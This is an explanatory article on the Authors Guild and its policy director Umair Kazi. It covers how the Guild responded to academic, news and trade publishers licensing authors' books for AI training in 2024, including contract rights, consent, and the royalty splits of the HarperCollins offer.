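# Umair Kazi and the Authors Guild on publishers' AI licensing deals

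## The Guild, Umair Kazi and the rights at stake before the 2024 deals

The Authors Guild, founded in 1912, is the largest professional organisation of writers in the United States. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its membership as 17,500, including novelists, biographers, historians and journalists. Since 2023 much of its work has concerned generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text on request and that developers build from very large collections of writing, including books. In 2024 publishers began to sell AI companies access to their authors' books and articles. The Guild judged those sales largely by standards it had set out in 2023.

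The Guild is not a union. Most of its members are self-employed, and under US antitrust law self-employed people who agree on a price risk a price-fixing suit. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, did not face this risk and won limits on AI from the studios in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. The Authors Guild relies on lobbying in Congress and the states, model contracts, lawsuits and legal help for members. Its lawyers review members' contracts and take up their disputes, and they handled a record 1,884 requests in 2025. The Guild can advise authors to refuse a publisher's terms but cannot refuse on their behalf.

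AI companies want books both to train models and for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To train a model, a developer copies texts into a dataset, splits them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to better predict the next token. A book's contribution is spread across billions of these numbers, and nobody can cleanly remove it without retraining the model. In RAG, the system looks up passages in a database when a user asks a question and draws its answer from them, in the Authors Guild's words, "without incorporating the material into the model". A publisher can end a RAG licence by withdrawing the text, but withdrawing it does not undo training.

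### Kazi and the 2023 hearing

Umair Kazi has directed the Guild's policy and advocacy work since at least 2023. He is a lawyer and a translator of Urdu poetry, and he previously advised Guild members on their publishing contracts as its staff attorney. According to the Copyright Society, his work now covers copyright, collective bargaining, antitrust and AI. The Authors Guild staff directory lists him as Director of Advocacy and Policy, but the listing seems to predate the reorganisation that the Authors Guild (2026) announced on November 30, 2026, with Ian Rosenberg as general counsel. Kazi's title since then is unconfirmed.

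Kazi made his fullest public statement on AI on October 4, 2023, at an online roundtable to which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had invited twelve people from the creative professions. He called it "inherently unfair to use copyrighted works to create highly profitable tech" that can also produce competing works, when the creators have not consented and have received no payment or credit. The word "unfair" has legal weight at the FTC, which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. The Authors Guild's news post *AG in Action* reproduces the remark from The Hollywood Reporter.

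Kazi also objected to what AI models produce. Anyone can now produce books cheaply and in bulk, and he warned of "a serious risk of market dilution" that would lower the economic and artistic value of human work. The FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023) records his examples. AI-generated titles had for a time dominated Amazon's bestseller list in young adult romance. Sellers were publishing fake books under renowned authors' names, and a developer had used ChatGPT to write the concluding volumes of George R. R. Martin's "A Song of Ice and Fire". One Guild member, who wrote marketing and web content, had lost 75% of their work to AI.

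This was thin evidence. One copywriter's loss of clients doesn't show much about writers in general, and those clients were probably buying a chatbot's general fluency, not an imitation of any particular book. Stronger support came later. The Guild says that the AI books of 2023 and 2024 were mostly crude knockoffs that a careful buyer could spot, and that large numbers of AI books meeting Amazon's minimum standards appeared only in 2025. The Guild gives no count, so even this is an observation by an interested, though well-placed, party.

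Kazi asked the FTC to make AI companies seek permission and pay before using creative works, and to do so separately when those works appear in outputs or when users put authors' names or titles into prompts. He also asked for labels on AI-generated text in online shops, opposed copyright for machine output, and wanted developers to publish complete lists of the copyrighted works in their training data. Authors who cannot find out whether a company has used their books cannot ask it for a fee. Kazi pointed to Books3, a pirated collection of roughly 200,000 books that Meta and Bloomberg had used for training. Authors had been able to look themselves up in it only because the dataset happened to be public, which he called "an anomaly".

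FTC staff partly agreed with Kazi. They wrote that training on protected work without the creator's consent, or selling the output, "may constitute an unfair method of competition", even where other laws permit the conduct. They also acknowledged that many of the participants' concerns were outside the agency's jurisdiction.

Kazi has made no known remarks on individual publishers' deals. The Guild's views on those deals come from unsigned statements and from its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger.

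### What authors grant and what they keep

Whose consent is needed to use a published book depends on the contract. A writer owns the copyright in a book from the moment of writing it. In a trade contract, the kind that novelists and popular historians sign with general publishers, the writer normally keeps the copyright and grants the publisher specific rights, such as the right to publish in hardback, paperback and ebook in certain languages and territories. Any right the author has not granted is a reserved right. Many authors reserve film rights, for example, and sell them separately.

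The grant usually includes some subsidiary rights, which let the publisher license the book to third parties, such as a foreign publisher that wants to translate it or a magazine that wants to print an excerpt. The contract sets how the author and publisher split the income from each kind of licence. An even split is common for some kinds, while for others the author gets three quarters or more.

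An author may receive nothing from the split at first, because the publisher recovers the advance it paid up front from the author's share of later income. Suppose an author received a $40,000 advance and the book has earned $25,000 in royalties. If the publisher sells a licence for $5,000 on an even split, the author's $2,500 reduces the outstanding $15,000, and the author receives no payment. Under a flow-through arrangement, the publisher would send the $2,500 at once. Most books never earn back their advance, so many authors would receive money from a licensing deal only if their contract had a flow-through term.

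Contracts from before the AI boom seldom mention training. A publisher may argue that broad wording about electronic or subsidiary uses already covers it. If that is right, the publisher can license the book and the author gets the agreed split. The Guild holds that the author did not grant a right that neither side had in mind, and so still owns it. Rasenberger took this position when HarperCollins made its AI deal in late 2024, telling Publishers Weekly that the deal did not mean publishers' contracts let them make AI deals without permission.

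Academic authors are often in a weaker position. Many sign a copyright assignment, which transfers the whole copyright to the publisher, and keep only the rights the contract gives back, such as permission to use an article in teaching. The publisher can then license the work without asking, and has to share the income only if the contract says so. Journal authors rarely receive any, and scholarly book authors get what their royalty clause provides. The Guild can argue breach of contract when a publisher licenses a trade book without asking, but where the author has assigned the copyright, it mostly has to argue from fairness and professional custom.

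### The Guild's programme in 2023

Kazi's phrase about inherent unfairness also appears almost word for word in the Authors Guild's comments to the US Copyright Office, which was gathering views on AI and copyright in 2023. He was giving the Guild's position at the FTC. In its comments, the Guild called for consent and compensation for all training on copyrighted works, public disclosure of training data and conspicuous labels on AI content. It also asked for a new economic right in an author's recognisable style, because copyright protects individual works and a model can imitate a writer's style without infringing any of them.

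To make payment practical, the Guild proposed collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for many authors at once and distributes the royalties. This would need an exemption from the antitrust rules that now keep the Guild from bargaining. For past use it suggested extended collective licensing, which several European countries operate. This falls short of full consent, because a licence normally covers authors who never joined the organisation unless they object. Such an opt-out may be the only workable way to pay for copying that has already happened, but several of Kazi's fellow participants at the FTC roundtable had denounced the same default.

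In a 2023 survey answered by more than 1,700 Guild members, 90% said AI companies should pay authors for training on their work, Publishers Weekly reported. Fewer, 65%, supported a collective licence, while 27% were unsure and 9% were against it. Many of the opponents did not want AI companies to use their books on any terms.

The Guild had meanwhile added a clause to its model contract that bars the use of a book to train generative AI without the author's permission. It added four more that year, including requirements that a publisher get the author's written consent before using AI for translation, audiobook narration or cover art. The training clause expressly reserves a right that is otherwise disputed. It helps only authors whose publishers agree to include it. It does not cover books already under contract or bind a technology company that takes its copy from a pirate site.

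In September 2023 the Guild sued OpenAI in federal court in New York, together with a group of authors that included John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R. R. Martin. It later added Microsoft as a defendant. The plaintiffs argue that mass copying of books for training is not fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The case was still open in September 2026, when the Guild publicised newly released court papers in *Unsealed Briefs in Authors’ Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026). The Guild had earlier said it expected no fair use ruling before late 2026 or early 2027.

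### Why sue and license at once

The Authors Guild lists both a lawsuit against copying and a campaign to sell permission for it among its activities. The Guild reasons that developers were already using the books, while authors received no payment and lacked, as it put it when it discussed the HarperCollins offer, "the power to say “no” or to insist on limits on output uses". It wants licensed use to replace unlicensed use, and the lawsuit is supposed to give companies a reason to buy licenses, since few will pay for what they can lawfully take for free.

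Licensing also helps the lawsuit, because judges deciding whether a use is fair consider, among other factors, its effect on the market for the work, including the market for licences. In comments to the White House, the Authors Guild (2025) cited dozens of AI licensing deals as proof that developers can get the books they need legally, and argued that taking them from pirate sites undermines a working market. It compared books to electricity and data centres, which AI companies are expected to pay for.

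Counting missed fees as a loss is circular, because a missed fee is a loss only if the author had a right to charge it, which is what the court has to decide. In a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees only where the licensing market was traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Under that test, every signed AI deal is useful evidence of such a market. Two federal judges in California, whose rulings do not bind the New York court, declined to count lost training fees as a harm in June 2025, in suits that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta. But Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, thought that a flood of competing machine-written works could defeat a fair use defence if authors produced the evidence, which those plaintiffs had not. Kazi had told the FTC something similar.

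The market is also weaker than the Guild's argument requires. In the same comments, the Guild conceded that, to its understanding, the big AI companies had turned down most recent offers from publishers and licensing bodies. Even a well-paid licence addresses only half of Kazi's case, because unless it restricts what the model may produce, the author has sold material that can be used to generate the cheap books Kazi warned about.

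The Guild's list of deals for the White House included those of Taylor & Francis and Wiley, two academic publishers. In July 2024 the Authors Guild (2024) had said it was "deeply concerned" about both because the publishers had not consulted their authors. The two positions are compatible, since a deal can show that buyers exist and still be unfair to the author. But the Guild is relying on deals it criticized in its dispute with the technology companies.

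## July 2024: academic and news publishers license work without asking authors

Taylor & Francis, which owns the Routledge imprint, publishes more than 2,700 academic journals and over 200,000 specialist books. Its parent company, the London-listed events group Informa, announced the publisher's first AI deal in a trading update for investors in May 2024. The update listed the agreement with Microsoft last among its highlights, below two executive appointments and a larger share buyback (Informa, 2024). Few authors read such documents, and there was no public protest for two months.

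Microsoft agreed to pay Informa more than $10 million initially, and further undisclosed sums in 2025, 2026 and 2027, for non-exclusive access to "Advanced Learning content and data", Informa's name for the book side of its business. The agreement limits verbatim extracts. The companies also planned to work on automated citation and on specialised AI agents to help authors and librarians with research. Informa said only that the texts would improve the "relevance and performance of AI systems", which could mean training, RAG or both.

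On July 17 Ruth Clemens, a lecturer in English literature at Leiden University, wrote on X that Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to Routledge's books, including her own, and that she would receive nothing. She had heard this as a rumour, according to Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers’ articles to Microsoft AI* (2024). Two days later The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research* confirmed the deal, which Informa had disclosed to its shareholders but not to the books' authors. Clemens told Times Higher Education that publishers "seem to have deliberately kept quiet about it".

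The sums grew on July 24, when Informa (2024) announced a second major AI partner and said it expected more than $75 million from such partnerships that year, roughly 8% of Taylor & Francis's 2024 revenue. It now said the publisher's archive would help train large language models. The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* (2024) reported that Taylor & Francis declined to name the second partner.

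### What the deals have earned

Wiley, an American publisher of journals, textbooks and professional books, had also sold book content for training. Its first two projects were worth $23 million and $21 million. AI licensing brought in $23 million in the fiscal year to April 2024 and $40 million in the next, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025* (2025), and Wiley signed an $18 million agreement with a third technology company. Licensing brought in another $49 million in fiscal 2026, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* (2026), for a three-year total of about $112 million. The fiscal 2026 amount was about 3% of Wiley's total revenue, which its results release, *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026), puts at $1,677 million.

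The income is also uneven. Wiley earned $29 million of its fiscal 2026 total in the first quarter, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). Taylor & Francis's one-off data sales in 2025 fell short of their 2024 level, which Informa (2026) called "exceptional", although the publisher signed another large contract in the first half of 2025. It signed no new one-off contracts in the first half of 2026, and its revenue for those six months fell 6% from a year earlier. Informa says it is still exploring licences with AI companies and other corporate buyers.

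Most of this money came from selling access to an existing archive, which a publisher can do only a limited number of times. Authors whom publishers didn't ask in 2024 may therefore have had no say in the most important decision.

### The Guild's statement of July 30, 2024

The Authors Guild responded to both publishers and several news companies in one unsigned statement. The Guild began by saying that, to its knowledge, none of the publishers had asked authors for permission or paid them.

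Taylor & Francis's replies to one of its authors support the Guild's position on permission. In *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI*, Salmons, who wrote three of the publisher's books, describes contacting it. An editor replied that supplying texts for training was "a fundamental aspect of a publisher's role" and consistent with its author agreements. The editor added that its standard contracts do not let authors opt out of a particular use. An editorial director later told Salmons that both AI companies already had the books and that the publisher could no longer withdraw them.

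The Guild may have been right that no money had yet arrived, but Taylor & Francis had acknowledged that it owed royalties where contracts provided for them. Six days before the Guild's statement, Informa had told investors that the deals would bring "additional royalties for authors", and Taylor & Francis was telling journalists that rights holders would receive royalties in line with their contracts. Journal authors seldom have a royalty clause, so they would usually receive nothing.

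Neither Informa nor Wiley appears to have published how much of the money has reached authors. If Taylor & Francis had spread $75 million evenly over 200,000 books, each would have earned $375, and a 20% royalty on that would have been $75. The actual amounts depend on how many titles the buyers took and on each author's contract. Johns Hopkins University Press expected a similar sum, less than $100 a book, from the deals it was planning in 2025, according to the American Association of University Professors article *Intellectual Property and Brainpower Versus AI in Academic Publishing*.

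The Guild also questioned whether the publishers owned the rights they had licensed. It accepted that academic publishers often take a full copyright assignment, but said this "is not always the case", so some of the licenses may have covered rights the publisher never held. This is plausible for a list of 200,000 books, since a publisher that buys another takes over its contracts, whatever their terms. Some of Salmons's contracts, for example, were with Stylus, a smaller press that Routledge later acquired. But the Guild named no book that a publisher had licensed without the right to do so. It asked members to send in their contracts for its lawyers to check, which suggests that it was still looking for cases.

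Many contracts let the publisher use a work in media or technologies "now or hereafter known", so that nobody has to renegotiate when a new format such as the ebook appears. The Guild's main legal argument was that these clauses cover new ways of getting a text to readers, while training is a "fundamentally distinct use" that could devalue writers' work by capturing their voice and style. It said authors keep the right to license their work for training unless the contract expressly grants it to the publisher. The Australian Society of Authors made much the same argument about the Taylor & Francis deal, saying that nobody contemplated training when the authors signed.

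Courts have reached different results on whether older contracts cover new technologies. In 1998 the federal appeals court in New York held that a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's "The Rite of Spring" in a film also let Disney sell "Fantasia" on video. In 2002 the same court refused to stop a company from selling ebooks of novels that Random House had the right to publish "in book form". Both decisions depended heavily on the wording of the contract. An author who granted narrow publishing rights therefore has a reasonable case against a publisher that licenses training, and a better one than an author who granted broad rights to sublicense or adapt the work. The Guild's rule that publishers need an express grant is stricter than the court's approach in the Disney case.

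The rule gives academics the least help when they have assigned their copyright to a publisher, which is when they most need it. A publisher that owns the copyright does not need a clause about future technology, and the Guild concedes that an author who has assigned copyright keeps only the rights named in the contract. The Guild nevertheless maintained in July 2024 that training goes "far beyond the original intentions" of even these agreements. That is a weak legal argument, because a new owner can normally use property in ways the seller did not foresee. In its library's guidance on generative AI, the University of Edinburgh tells researchers that publishers who own the copyright do not need their consent.

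So for assigned work the Guild has to rely on the last step of its argument, that training on a writer's work without permission is "grossly unfair and unethical" whoever holds the copyright. Peter Dalsgaard, a professor of information studies at Aarhus University who had published with Taylor & Francis, similarly told Omnibus that the publisher "may well have the law on their side", but that authors had agreed to publication in a particular journal and now felt deceived. Doctoral students often can't take their work elsewhere, as senior professors can, because an academic career depends on publishing in prestigious journals. Their signature on a standard assignment is therefore poor evidence that they agreed to everything the publisher might later do.

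Taylor & Francis answered that licensing helps authors' ideas "make the fullest possible contribution". Thomas Lancaster, a computing lecturer at Imperial College London, gave the deal some support, telling Times Higher Education that Microsoft deserved credit for seeking licences when it could have taken whatever free content it found. These are decent reasons to license academic work, but they don't justify doing so without telling the author. Lancaster also said that many researchers do not realise how much they give away when they assign copyright.

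The Guild called for prior consent in the headline of its statement, but it asked less of publishers that had already signed deals, requesting that they "promptly offer opt-outs or compensation". An opt-out could do little for books already delivered for training, as Salmons had discovered. On compensation, Taylor & Francis could reply that it was already paying whatever its contracts required. The Guild did not say what further payment would be fair until the HarperCollins offer that autumn, which concerned trade books.

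### News publishers

The statement also named News Corp, the Associated Press, Reuters, The Atlantic and Vox Media as companies that had licensed their articles for AI uses and, to the Guild's knowledge, had not asked or paid the writers. The Guild's legal position is even weaker here, because US law treats the employer as the author when staff write as part of their jobs, so a staff reporter has no copyright to assign or withhold. The Guild referred to publications that acquire work from writers under an assignment, but it did not distinguish freelancers from employees.

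Freelancers have a better claim, supported by a 2001 precedent. The Supreme Court ruled that The New York Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by licensing their articles to electronic databases without permission. Publishers responded by demanding broader rights in their freelance contracts. A freelancer who signed one of those contracts may have no more say over AI licensing than an academic who assigned the copyright. The Guild asked publishers to compensate "all authors and journalists" whose work they had licensed. For employed journalists, that request is an appeal to fairness or a matter for union bargaining.

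### Publishers that asked

Cambridge University Press started asking its authors for permission to license their books to AI companies in the same month that Informa announced its Microsoft deal. Leiter Reports (2024), a philosophy blog, printed an email in which the press told an author that AI companies had begun to request licences and asked to include the author's book. Authors who agreed signed an addendum to their contract, and the press treated silence as a refusal.

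The press did this although it thought it probably had the rights already. Ben Denne, who directs the press's academic books, said in an interview, Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), that the clause on derivative uses in its contracts "technically does cover us". But the press decided to seek additional consent because nobody had known about the technology when they signed. The Guild had used the same fact to argue that the contracts did not cover training. Cambridge treated it as a reason to ask authors even if the contracts did cover training, so its argument does not depend on how a court would read the clause.

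By October 2024 the press was writing to 20,000 authors to ask permission. In The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors*, Mandy Hill, its managing director, called the effort a "huge extra investment" that would delay deals. Hill said she understood why other publishers had not done the same. In March 2025 Denne still had no deal to announce, while Informa had expected more than $75 million from its own deals in 2024. Later in 2025 Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* reported that the press had consulted more than 40,000 authors, that a majority had opted in, and that it had signed a "significant revenue-generating deal" covering part of its list. *Generative AI* did not name the customer or give the price.

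Authors who opt in receive 20% of net revenue. When a customer buys books for training, the press divides the fee among the titles in the deal and pays the royalty on each title's share. When it can get accurate figures on how often a system draws on each book, as with RAG, it pays by use. Denne expected training licences to run for two to five years, after which the customer would destroy the dataset but keep the models it had built. He also called attribution a "red line" and said some companies had told the press that what it wanted was impossible.

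The scheme requires every co-author of a book to agree, so one refusal or unanswered email blocks licensing, which had held up a sizeable number of books. But in a volume of essays, the editor decides for the contributors, because the press considers it impossible to contact them all. New contracts include AI licensing by default, and authors who object must ask for the clause to be removed. Johns Hopkins did less to get consent for its older books in 2025, giving authors a deadline by which to opt out.

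The AAUP faced the same choice with its own magazine, *Academe*. JSTOR, a digital archive of scholarly journals, offered to include the magazine in AI deals, with revenue split 60–40 between publication and archive. The AAUP declined, partly because individual authors could not have opted out, although it could have held back particular issues. It had learned that a publisher acting alone might get a thousandth of a penny per word. At that rate, the magazine's entire archive of 39 million words would bring in about $390.

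### What academic authors say they want

The Guild mainly represents trade writers, so it matters whether academics share its view. In late 2024 the MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its book authors whether, and on what terms, they would support licensing their work to train language models. More than 850 replied in their own words. Brand, Carrera and colleagues sorted the replies into categories and published the results in 2025. Half of the respondents were open to licensing or supported it under certain conditions, and about 10% were ambivalent or undecided. Only 3% accepted use without consent, payment or credit, and another 3% asked only for credit. Brand and colleagues give no percentage for outright refusals, but if each reply fell into a single category, about a third of the replies are unaccounted for.

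These numbers come from one non-profit publisher, MIT Press, which has a strong list in science, technology and the arts. The press, directed by Amy Brand, ran the survey to guide its own licensing. Only about one author in seven replied, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so. Sorting the free-text answers also required judgement. Some authors counted as open to licensing were merely resigned to it, such as one who disagreed with the practice but thought it "inevitable". The percentages therefore give only a rough picture of the views of those who replied.

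Even so, the result fits what happened at Cambridge, where most authors who were offered an actual contract signed it. Both suggest that a publisher that asks permission can expect to license a good part of its list, and that one that doesn't ask will license many books against their authors' wishes. On consent, at least, scholars shared the concerns that the Guild raised and that novelists held.

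The MIT Press authors disagreed about a fair price. Some expected pennies, and at least one proposed hundreds of thousands of dollars per book. Most wanted reliable attribution when their work significantly informed an answer, and many said that publishers should refuse any AI company that could not provide it. RAG can link an answer to the passage it came from, but standard training can't reliably do so because, as one respondent pointed out, nobody can trace an answer back to the books that shaped it. The Guild had asked publishers for opt-outs or compensation but had not mentioned credit, apart from a passing reference to moral rights.

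## November and December 2024: the HarperCollins offer and the Guild's fair split

On Friday, November 15, 2024, the author and television writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted an email on Bluesky about his 2017 picture book, "Santa's Husband". In it, the agency that had represented him on the book relayed an offer from the publisher, HarperCollins, to pay him $2,500 if he let "a large tech company" use the book to train a language model. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles* reported that Kibblesmith declined and called the offer "abominable". HarperCollins soon confirmed the deal, becoming the first of the Big Five, the largest US trade publishers, to license books for AI training.

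HarperCollins, a subsidiary of News Corp, said the licence covered "select nonfiction backlist titles", meaning older books. The selection was evidently looser than that, since it included "Santa's Husband", a story about a Black Santa and his white husband. Cader (2024) reported in *Harper Strikes Deal to License Nonfiction Books for AI* that the first offers went to "a modest set of authors". The Authors Guild soon put the number in the thousands. They included British authors and more than 150 Australians.

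Each author had to opt in by signing an amendment to the book's contract. The licence was non-exclusive and ran for three years. The technology company would pay $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher, with the author's half as a flow-through payment. On a picture book, the author could have to share that half with the illustrator. According to Lit Hub's *HarperCollins is selling their authors’ work to AI tech*, Kibblesmith and his illustrator would get $1,250 each.

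The fee was high compared with the academic deals, at about thirteen times the $375 a book that Taylor & Francis's 2024 AI income would come to if spread evenly over its list. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure of training data, calculated in *HarperCollins, Microsoft AI deal sets first public price for training data* (2024) that a typical book of 75,000 words would earn 2.2 cents a word per year. Because the fee was flat, a picture book would earn far more per word than a long biography.

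HarperCollins did not name the buyer, and the agency told Kibblesmith that the publisher had to keep the company's identity confidential. Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft, citing one unnamed person. According to Publishers Lunch, the same person said that Microsoft wanted the books for a model it had not yet announced and did not plan to generate new books without human authors. If Bloomberg was right, the buyer was a defendant in the Guild's lawsuit. The Guild assured authors that the deal would not affect any damages they might win in that suit.

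### Limits on the model's output

The licence limited what the model could reproduce. The Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) gives the fullest account, based partly on a conversation with the head of HarperCollins Australia. The model could output no more than 200 consecutive words and/or 5% of a book's text in one user session. The AI company had to forbid commercial users from trying to infringe the books' copyright, watch for infringement and deal promptly with any breach it learned of. It also promised not to scrape an agreed list of pirate websites.

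Five per cent of a 75,000-word book is 3,750 words, or about fourteen pages. The Australian society asked what would stop a user from collecting a book in small pieces over many sessions. It also noted that the terms did not address attribution, which matters to nonfiction authors whose findings a chatbot may repeat without credit or attribute to the wrong person.

The Guild called limits of this kind "crucial" because they keep a model from producing text that harms the value of the books. But the published terms restrict only copying, so a model could comply with them and still summarise a book, imitate its author or help someone write a competing title, which was the harm Umair Kazi had described to the FTC. Kazi later said in WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that a licence could address this too, since an author might allow training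 but forbid output such as summaries and sequels.

The piracy pledge was also limited because it bound only the licensee, as the Transparency Coalition pointed out. Microsoft's Copilot assistant used models from OpenAI, which was not a party to the agreement.

### Consent on fixed terms

The Guild praised HarperCollins for asking each author individually and using a separate agreement. It saw the separate agreement as acknowledging that training was "outside of the original publishing agreement". Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly that HarperCollins agreed that the deal was "a one off" and set no precedent for future contracts. Agents also told the magazine that the amendments did not try to establish a new AI licensing right.

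In its public statement, HarperCollins called the deal attractive and said that authors could opt in or pass, but it did not discuss who owned the right. A publisher can ask for permission that it thinks it doesn't need, as Cambridge University Press had done. The amendments are therefore good evidence of how HarperCollins meant to treat its authors, but weaker evidence of how it would read their contracts in court. In *AI Licensing for Authors*, the publishing journalist Jane Friedman was careful to write that the Big Five had so far "proceeded as if they agree" with the Guild.

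There was little evidence at the time of how the other four publishers would handle AI licensing. Simon & Schuster said it was not in talks to license books for training. Hachette said it had licensed none and would consult authors and agents closely before making any move. Penguin Random House said it had nothing to share, though it had recently added a ban on AI training to its copyright pages. Macmillan did not respond.

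Authors could refuse the HarperCollins offer, but most could not change it. The agency's email told Kibblesmith that several hundred authors had already agreed to the terms, "so individual negotiation at this point isn’t possible". Giada Pistilli, head of ethics at the AI platform Hugging Face, welcomed the payments in such deals but regretted that authors had little room to negotiate, according to Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company amid rising copyright tensions* (2024). The Guild understood that HarperCollins had worked comments from agents and authors into the amendments, so a few people probably influenced the terms before other authors saw them.

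Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, was glad that HarperCollins was trying to earn money from AI, but he told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy, largely because they did not know who was buying. He found it hard to imagine advising an author on a deal "if we don't know who the buyer is". Withholding the buyer's name is a serious defect in a scheme that depends on authors' consent, because an author might accept money from one AI company and refuse it from another. An author with a claim against Microsoft would want to know that Microsoft was the customer.

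Gottlieb also doubted that a three-year term meant much, since nobody can untrain a model. When the licence ends, the company must renew it or stop using the books for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and testing, but it can apparently keep any model it has already built. The Australian society asked why a company would renew if each new model builds on the last one. A company might renew to train another model from scratch, but an author can't count on that and may never receive more than the first $2,500.

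Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly, in reply to the sceptics, "We can’t bury our heads in the sand." She said that AI was here to stay and that the Guild wanted its use of books to be licensed rather than treated as fair use. She also said that an author with ten HarperCollins titles could earn a meaningful sum. Ten titles would bring in $25,000, but only if the buyer selected all ten, and few authors have that many nonfiction books with one publisher. Publishers Weekly quotes no answer from her on the secrecy or on what happens after three years.

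Her case for licensing would not have persuaded Kibblesmith, who objected to the purpose of the deal. He wrote that he might accept a billion dollars, or enough never to work again, "since that’s the ultimate goal of this technology". In a statement to The A.V. Club, printed in *HarperCollins is asking authors to sell their books to the A.I. woodchipper*, he said publishers were "chasing short money" because they thought they were finished. He expected readers to split into two markets, those who want contact with other people and those content with text made to order. The Guild did not object to his refusal, since it wanted authors to be able to say no.

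Kibblesmith's view may not have been typical. In a British survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers, authors were not necessarily opposed to AI training. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 91% made permission a condition, 96% made fair compensation a condition, and 81% said they would welcome a collective licence. The society had an interest in the result because it might run such a licence itself. The answers also don't show how many of these authors would have taken $2,500 from an unnamed company.

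### Who owns the right to license training

On December 12, 2024, the Guild explained its reasoning in *AI Licensing for Authors*, another unsigned statement. It repeated its July argument that a licence to publish does not include AI training. Training, it said, is not a new format, market or means of distribution for a book.

The Guild then argued that subsidiary rights cover only forms of a book that people can read, and that a training dataset is not one of them. It had seen no contract that listed training among these rights. It concluded that training is a right reserved to the author, so a publisher needs a separate agreement, and the author may refuse or license the book independently. The Guild accepted that a publisher might use AI internally to make its operations more efficient, but did not accept that it could license books to companies developing AI products.

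The Guild acknowledged that some publishers had cited contract clauses on "other digital" or "other electronic" rights as authority to license AI training. It thought they were wrong, and added that such clauses typically require the publisher to consult the author or get their approval before granting a licence. A publisher that only has to consult the author can still grant the licence over the author's objection.

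HarperCollins had won a case on an electronic rights clause ten years earlier. In 1971 Jean Craighead George signed a contract with the company's predecessor for her children's novel "Julie of the Wolves". The contract provided for licences to use the book in information systems or by "electronic means now known or hereafter invented". In 2011 George sold the ebook rights to another publisher, Open Road, and HarperCollins sued. In *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP* (2014), Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled that the clause covered ebooks, although no commercial market for them had existed in 1971.

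George's contract also reserved to her all rights she had not specifically granted, including any that might come into existence later. Buchwald gave this clause no weight, quoting the appeals court's statement in the Disney case that such a clause "contributes nothing to the definition of the boundaries of the license". The same objection applies to the last step of the Guild's argument. Authors keep the rights they have not granted, but that doesn't help decide whether they granted a particular right. The Guild's case depends on its reading of the publishing and subsidiary rights clauses, and New York's federal courts interpret such clauses without a presumption in favour of either side.

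The Guild's reading is strong for a plain trade contract, because the right to publish in book form, along with listed rights to translations and excerpts, does not naturally include selling a text for a machine to process. A clause like George's gives the publisher a stronger argument, since a collection of training texts in a company's computers is arguably an information system. The Guild can answer that Buchwald treated the ebook as an extension of "book form", and that an ebook, unlike training, still brings the text to a reader. Buchwald had no reason to consider training, and she warned that her decision might have little application beyond George's contract.

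Even if the clause did cover training, HarperCollins would have needed George's written consent for each licence and would have had to split the proceeds equally with her. An author with the same clause could still refuse a licence, but one who agreed would get 50%, the same share HarperCollins offered in 2024. George's agents, not the publisher, wrote the clause, as Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules for HarperCollins in Open Road E-book Dispute* explains. The law professor James Grimmelmann found it ironic that words meant to protect the author had shown that the publisher held electronic rights.

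Authors Alliance, which advises mainly academic authors, was less reassuring than the Guild. In a passage of *What happens when your publisher licenses your work for AI training?* (2024) that Digital Scholarship reprints, it said that many contracts are broad enough to let publishers license training without asking authors, but that others are much narrower. The two organisations differ largely because they have different contracts in mind. Ken Brooks, a consultant to publishers, came close to the Guild's view of older trade books. In Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024), he warned publishers that they might have to ask authors and agents for rights that the original contracts had not granted.

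### What a fair split would pay

The Guild had objected to HarperCollins's equal split from the start. It argued that the right to license a book for AI training belonged to the author, whose writing made the book valuable for that purpose. It thought a publisher that arranged a licence was acting as an agent and should receive an agent's fee, plus payment for extra work such as preparing files and descriptive data. In December the Guild put the author's fair share of most deals at 75 to 85%. The upper figure reflects the 15% that literary agents usually take, and the lower one allows up to 25% for a publisher that did more.

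The table applies these shares to HarperCollins's $5,000 fee. The last column covers the case where the book still has to earn $10,000 to cover its advance and the publisher counts the author's share toward that amount.

| Author's share | Author's amount | Publisher's amount | Advance still unearned without flow-through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% (some academic presses) | $1,250 | $3,750 | $8,750 |
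| 50% (HarperCollins) | $2,500 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 75% (Guild, lower figure) | $3,750 | $1,250 | $6,250 |
| 85% (Guild, upper figure) | $4,250 | $750 | $5,750 |

The Guild's formula would give a HarperCollins author $1,250 to $1,750 more per title. For an author with an unearned advance, however, flow-through matters more than the percentage. An author on a 25% split with flow-through gets $1,250 at once, while even an 85% share without it is credited against the advance and produces no immediate payment. That credit brings the author closer to earning royalties, but if the book never earns back the remaining $5,750, the author receives none of the licence money and the publisher in effect keeps the whole $5,000. HarperCollins had agreed to flow-through, so the author would receive the full $2,500, less any agent's commission.

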